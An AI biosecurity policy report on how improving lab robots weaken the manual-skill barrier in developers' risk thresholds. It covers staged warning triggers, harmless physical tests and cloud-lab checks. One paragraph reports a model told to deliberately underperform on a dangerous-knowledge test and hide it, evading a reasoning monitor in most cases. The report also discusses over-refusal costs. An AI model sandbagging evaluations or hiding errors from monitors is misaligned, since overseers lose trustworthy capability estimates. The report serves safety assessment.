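Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its critical level by expected harm. A model reaches that level if its help to people with low to medium resources adds expected harm on a severe scale. The difficulty of laboratory work can lower the estimate of harm, but an outsider can't tell by how much. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* calls such estimates highly uncertain because there is so little historical data.

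The UK AI Security Institute's studies of novices in real laboratories measure how much AI improves people's hands-on work, so they don't show how well robots can do that work either.

OpenAI is more open about physical barriers to nuclear weapons, naming access to fissile material and specialised equipment as reasons why success would be difficult. Outsiders could check biological assessments more easily if developers listed physical barriers in the same way.

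### Separating the claims

A judgement that a model poses low or moderate biological risk usually combines several claims. Better robots would affect some of them much more than others.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | Effect of better robots |
|---|---|---|
| **Planning:** the model can't provide a workable plan or correct it when something fails | Written tests and expert review | Little direct effect |
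| **Execution:** the user can't carry out the plan | Trials with novices and tests with robots | Weakens the claim directly |
| **Equipment:** the user can't get access to a suitable laboratory | Checks on laboratories and suppliers | Mixed, because a robot can use ordinary equipment but someone still has to obtain it |
| **Materials:** the user can't obtain what the plan requires | Audits of how suppliers screen orders | Leaves the claim standing |

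Developers no longer rely much on the planning claim for the leading models. They treat these models as able to help novices, partly because they can't rule it out. If robots weaken the execution claim, most of the remaining protection will come from controls on materials and equipment. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls for better screening of synthesis orders and more resilient supply chains, and both would still be useful if anyone could buy a skilled robot.

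The claims aren't independent, because a general-purpose model can get better at planning experiments and at controlling robots in the same release, which could weaken two barriers at once. But removing one barrier doesn't remove the rest.

Robots would also matter more for some users than for others. Anthropic's lower threshold concerns people with basic training, who may lack manual skill. Its higher threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, which already has that skill. Robots would help such a team mainly by letting it run more experiments, much as they did for GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory.

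### Three policies

The first option is to keep counting manual skill as a barrier until someone shows that it no longer is one. The evidence for the barrier is good today, because most novices in the Active Site trial failed at the core tasks and robots are still unreliable at delicate work.

Safeguards also hinder legitimate science. Scientists with PhDs wrote OpenAI's questions on unpublished protocols from procedures they had used themselves, and refusals account for the 15-point difference between Astra's two scores. A researcher with a similar problem might get no answer. Under this policy, proof could also come too late, because people may have been able to misuse similar robots for months by the time one has clearly replaced a technician.

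A developer could instead stop counting the barrier now. Developers have acted before they had proof. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card treats the product as High in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic took a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4. Not counting the barrier is simple and protects against measurement errors. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* acknowledges that the company's assessments rely on assumptions that are hard to test.

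The drawbacks of this policy depend on the threshold. Astra already has the safeguards for High, so ignoring the skill barrier at that level would change little. At Critical, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified strong enough safeguards. Halting because a model can write good plans, when no robot can carry them out, would be a serious mistake. Developers might also stop measuring physical work if the result could no longer affect their decisions.

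Under the third policy, developers add safeguards in stages as warning signs appear. *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* proposes adding levels between the existing thresholds to track how far a model has reduced particular bottlenecks. Google DeepMind already has part of such a system, with a lower "tracked" level for significant but not severe harm and "alert thresholds" meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment.

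| Policy | If robots improve slowly | If robots improve quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Keep counting the barrier | Scientists keep broad access, with little added risk | Safeguards arrive after people need them |
| Stop counting it now | Years of unnecessary refusals, and possibly halted development | Safeguards are already in place |
| Use staged warning signs | Some spending on tests and false alarms | Safeguards arrive in time if the signs come early enough |

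The staged policy is the best default, but it depends on systems doing their best when tested. When OpenAI told Astra to deliberately do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. This shows that Astra can hide deliberate errors when told to, but not that it tends to do so on its own. A robot that fumbles on purpose could be just as hard to spot, which is a reason to leave a wide margin.

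The staged policy also assumes that a developer can tighten safeguards later. METR points out that this holds for a model that stays on the developer's servers, but not for an irreversible release. Once people have downloaded a model, they can connect it to any robot built later. For such a release, the developer should assume that manual skill will stop being a barrier during the model's useful life.

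### How much warning is enough?

Suppose it takes six months from the decision to act to have working safeguards, and a robot now succeeds in half of its attempts at a typical bench action, so its odds of success are 1. In the year to August 2026, the odds in Playground's index doubled every 41 weeks. At that pace, the robot's odds would rise to 2^(26/41), or about 1.6, in six months, and it would succeed 61% of the time. At the autumn pace of one doubling every five weeks, its odds would rise to about 37, and it would succeed 97% of the time.

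The odds of success seem to grow only about 0.6 times as fast as the odds in the index, so the autumn pace is closer to one doubling every eight weeks. At that pace, the robot would still reach 90% success in six months.

A developer should begin its response when the robot's odds of success reach *D* ÷ 2^(*w*/*d*), where *D* is the odds at which the robot becomes a concern, *w* is the warning time needed and *d* is the time the odds take to double.

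The table uses a danger level of 95% success per action, or odds of 19 to 1. At that level, a robot that can't correct its errors would complete about one 41-action protocol in eight, which could be enough for someone who needed only one success. The last column allows for a robot passing the trigger just after a test, with nobody finding out until the next test six months later.

| Odds double every | Success after six months, starting at 50% | Trigger with continuous testing | Trigger with a test every six months |
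|---|---|---|---|
| 41 weeks | 61% | 92% | 89% |
| 5 months | 70% | 89% | 78% |
| 8 weeks | 90% | 67% | 17% |
| 5 weeks | 97% | 34% | 1% |

A fixed trigger of 80% would give ample warning at the slowest pace of progress but far too little at the fastest, so developers have to base triggers on the rate of change as well as the current score. Google DeepMind allows for this in principle, since it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if rapid progress erodes its safety margin.

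The 1% trigger in the last row is unworkable, because a robot at that level would look useless and no developer would start an expensive response to it. At the pace in that row, twice-yearly tests can't give six months' warning, so the developer has to test more often or respond faster by building the safeguards in advance. Monthly tests would raise the trigger from 1% to 22%.

Real progress also comes in jumps. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives results on a simulated version of RoboDojo of 27.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 64.9% for its successor, Fable 5.2. If these are success rates, the odds of success rose almost fivefold in one release. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers to vetted biologists as its most capable model for their research. Robot skill and biological ability can therefore rise on the same day. Anthropic lists the robot result alongside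 coding and office work, but biosecurity assessors should read it too.

Small tests add uncertainty. A robot that succeeds in 17 of 50 attempts has a measured rate of 34%, but its true rate could easily be anywhere from 22% to 48%. A cautious developer would act when the top of that range reaches the trigger. This rule also gives the developer a reason to run larger tests, which narrow the range.

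Cybersecurity offers a recent example of short warning. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before, based on evaluations from the previous few days. Assessors may get more notice of physical skills, which require a robot while hacking does not, but a model that people can connect to existing robot arms could remove much of that extra time.

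### What the stages could be

The four milestones from the start of this report can serve as warning signs. Each should trigger a response when a robot reaches it, or when the current trend suggests that a robot will reach it within the time needed to respond, whichever comes first.

| Warning sign, on harmless tasks | Response |
|---|---|
| A robot does one bench task about as well as a trained person in a familiar laboratory | Developers start building safeguards for models that control laboratory robots, and test every month or two |
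| It does the same in unfamiliar laboratories, with no engineer on site | Developers turn on those safeguards and stop counting a lack of basic bench skill as a barrier |
| It completes a whole protocol without help in at least one run in ten | Developers stop counting manual skill altogether and test directly for OpenAI's second Critical condition, using harmless substitutes |
| Robots that can do this become affordable for many laboratories | Governments and suppliers strengthen controls on materials, on the assumption that manual skill no longer protects anyone |

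The third sign is deliberately weaker than milestone 3, which requires dependable work, because the users that capability assessments are concerned about may not need commercial reliability.

False alarms are likely. A robot might do well in tests with food dye but fail at sterile work, or a new model might suit the test tasks unusually well. The early responses are therefore ones a developer can reverse, such as extra testing and monitoring. The most burdensome decisions come at the third stage, when there is more evidence.

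### Physical tests on harmless tasks

Assessors can measure the relevant skills without using dangerous organisms. The tasks could include diluting food dye, weighing table salt, opening a bottle and keeping a harmless liquid free of contamination. A good set would cover the types of movement that matter and include at least one complete protocol.

Developers should run the tests with each major model and publish the results in the system card. A useful report would cover:

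- **The best method of control.** A model may write a program, direct each movement or supervise a specialised robot model. Success rates for these methods have differed widely on the same robot, so testing only one could badly underestimate what a user could do.
- **Transfer.** The robot should repeat the tasks in at least two laboratories that the developer has not seen, and the report should include the time it needs to adjust.
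- **Error recovery.** Assessors should record how many mistakes the robot notices, how many it repairs, and how often it presents a wrong result as correct.
- **Human help.** The report should list every intervention, including each time someone resets the scene or restarts the program.
- **Refusals.** A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may not refuse it when controlling a robot arm, so the report should include tests like Robocurve's with a doll.

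Using the same robot arm each time would show how much of any improvement comes from the model. Assessors would also need to repeat the tests about once a year with the best hardware available, because a better gripper or touch sensor could raise the scores of models that are already public.

These tests could fit into a normal release schedule. At the current speed and cost of the hardest RoboDojo tasks, 1,000 attempts would take 50 hours of robot time and $11,500 in model fees. Staff, repairs and resetting the scene would add to that, but several robots could share the work.

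### What human trials can add

Robot tests can't show what a person with a robot would achieve. That requires human trials, which are slow. METR reports that a team of four worked on the Active Site trial for more than a year, while companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. By the time the trial's results came out in 2026, the models its participants had used were no longer the latest.

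Money is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. The trial cost $1.9 million, while two well-known sets of written biology questions cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million. In its commentary, METR says the main shortage is of skilled staff, especially people who can run such a complicated operation.

The commentary proposes running a large trial about every six months and using faster tests for each release in between. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so organisers can add another AI model fairly easily once they have recruited the participants. They could also add a group that directs a laboratory robot. If all the groups did the same harmless tasks, and the judges didn't know who had produced each sample, the trial would directly measure how much of the skill barrier the robot removed.

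Such a trial would be most useful for checking whether robots' scores on the quick tests track how well novices do experiments with them. The triggers would be too sensitive if scores rose but novices who used the robots completed no more experiments, and too late if those novices did much better than expected from the scores. A trial every six months would be a poor trigger by itself, because at the fastest pace the robot's odds of success could grow 37-fold between trials.

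Trials of expert teams will be harder still, because experts take longer to recruit and there is no agreed way to score success on new research. Anthropic's higher threshold already depends on evidence of this kind. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, highlights how much the judgement about that threshold relies on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test it identified for the threshold dated from May 2026 and involved designing RNA sequences on a computer.

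METR's commentary also separates the decision of when to start developing a safeguard from that of when it has to work reliably. Filters for dangerous biology questions probably took teams of engineers months to build. A developer that waits to start until a trial shows a serious risk will spend those months either exposed to that risk or unable to release its model. Starting early also gives the developer time to reduce wrongful refusals, so the safeguard would do less harm if the alarm turned out to be false.

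### Expiry dates for risk judgements

A judgement that depends on robots being clumsy should have an expiry date. OpenAI already records foreseeable conditions that could invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk. An expiry date would also help protect against changes that nobody foresaw or noticed.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how long a judgement can last. A robot that succeeds half the time needs 4.2 doublings of its odds to reach 95%. If a response takes six months, the judgement should expire six months before that point:

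| Odds double every | Time to reach 95% | Judgement should expire after |
|---|---|---|
| 41 weeks | 174 weeks | 148 weeks |
| 5 months | 92 weeks | 66 weeks |
| 8 weeks | 34 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 5 weeks | 21 weeks | It has already expired |

Nobody knows how fast robots will improve, so a judgement about physical work that stayed valid for long would be hard to defend. Three to six months is a reasonable default, with a new physical test required for renewal. Anthropic publishes its risk reports on the same schedule, so each report could renew or withdraw the previous judgement. If progress slowed for a year or more, developers could extend the period.

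Some events should prompt developers to revisit a judgement early. Anthropic publishes extra analyses between its regular reports when it deploys a significantly more capable model, or finds that one it uses internally poses much greater risks of certain kinds. These triggers concern the company's own models, but the danger from an existing model could also rise because another company releases a cheap, dexterous robot or a cloud laboratory starts to offer a new kind of procedure. Developers should add such outside events to their triggers and make someone responsible for watching for them.

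### Checks at automated laboratories

Cloud laboratories can already do some physical work for people who lack the skill, so their safeguards matter before general-purpose robots improve.

A laboratory can first confirm the customer's identity and institution, ask what the work is for, and require a named person to take responsibility for any order that an AI agent places. AI developers already do something similar. Anthropic, for example, gives life scientists access to Mythos 5.2 only after they pass its verification programme. A laboratory would need to fully vet a regular customer only once, with occasional renewals, so the cost per experiment could be small.

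The laboratory also has to check the order, because a trustworthy customer can make a mistake or lose control of an account. Human review of every plate would be too slow for a project as large as the one with GPT-5. Instead, the laboratory could approve a range of materials and operations at the start and have software hold anything outside that range until a specialist has reviewed it. In the GPT-5 project, a safety check could have run alongside the program that rejected unworkable designs.

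Requests for new procedures are another good point for review, because the laboratory's engineers already have to examine each one. As AI makes that engineering faster, laboratories may be tempted to drop the examination. They should still have a person decide whether to approve each request, even when the engineering no longer requires it.

Voluntary checks put careful companies at a disadvantage if customers can switch to companies that skip them. A common standard would reduce that problem, especially if laboratories kept records, reported serious concerns to a shared contact point and let outside auditors test their checks with harmless orders. Governments could support the standard by requiring it for publicly funded work.

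These checks don't apply to someone who owns a capable robot. If the robot uses a model on a developer's servers, the developer can still monitor how people use the model and cut off access. If the robot runs a downloaded model, the main remaining checks are on the materials.
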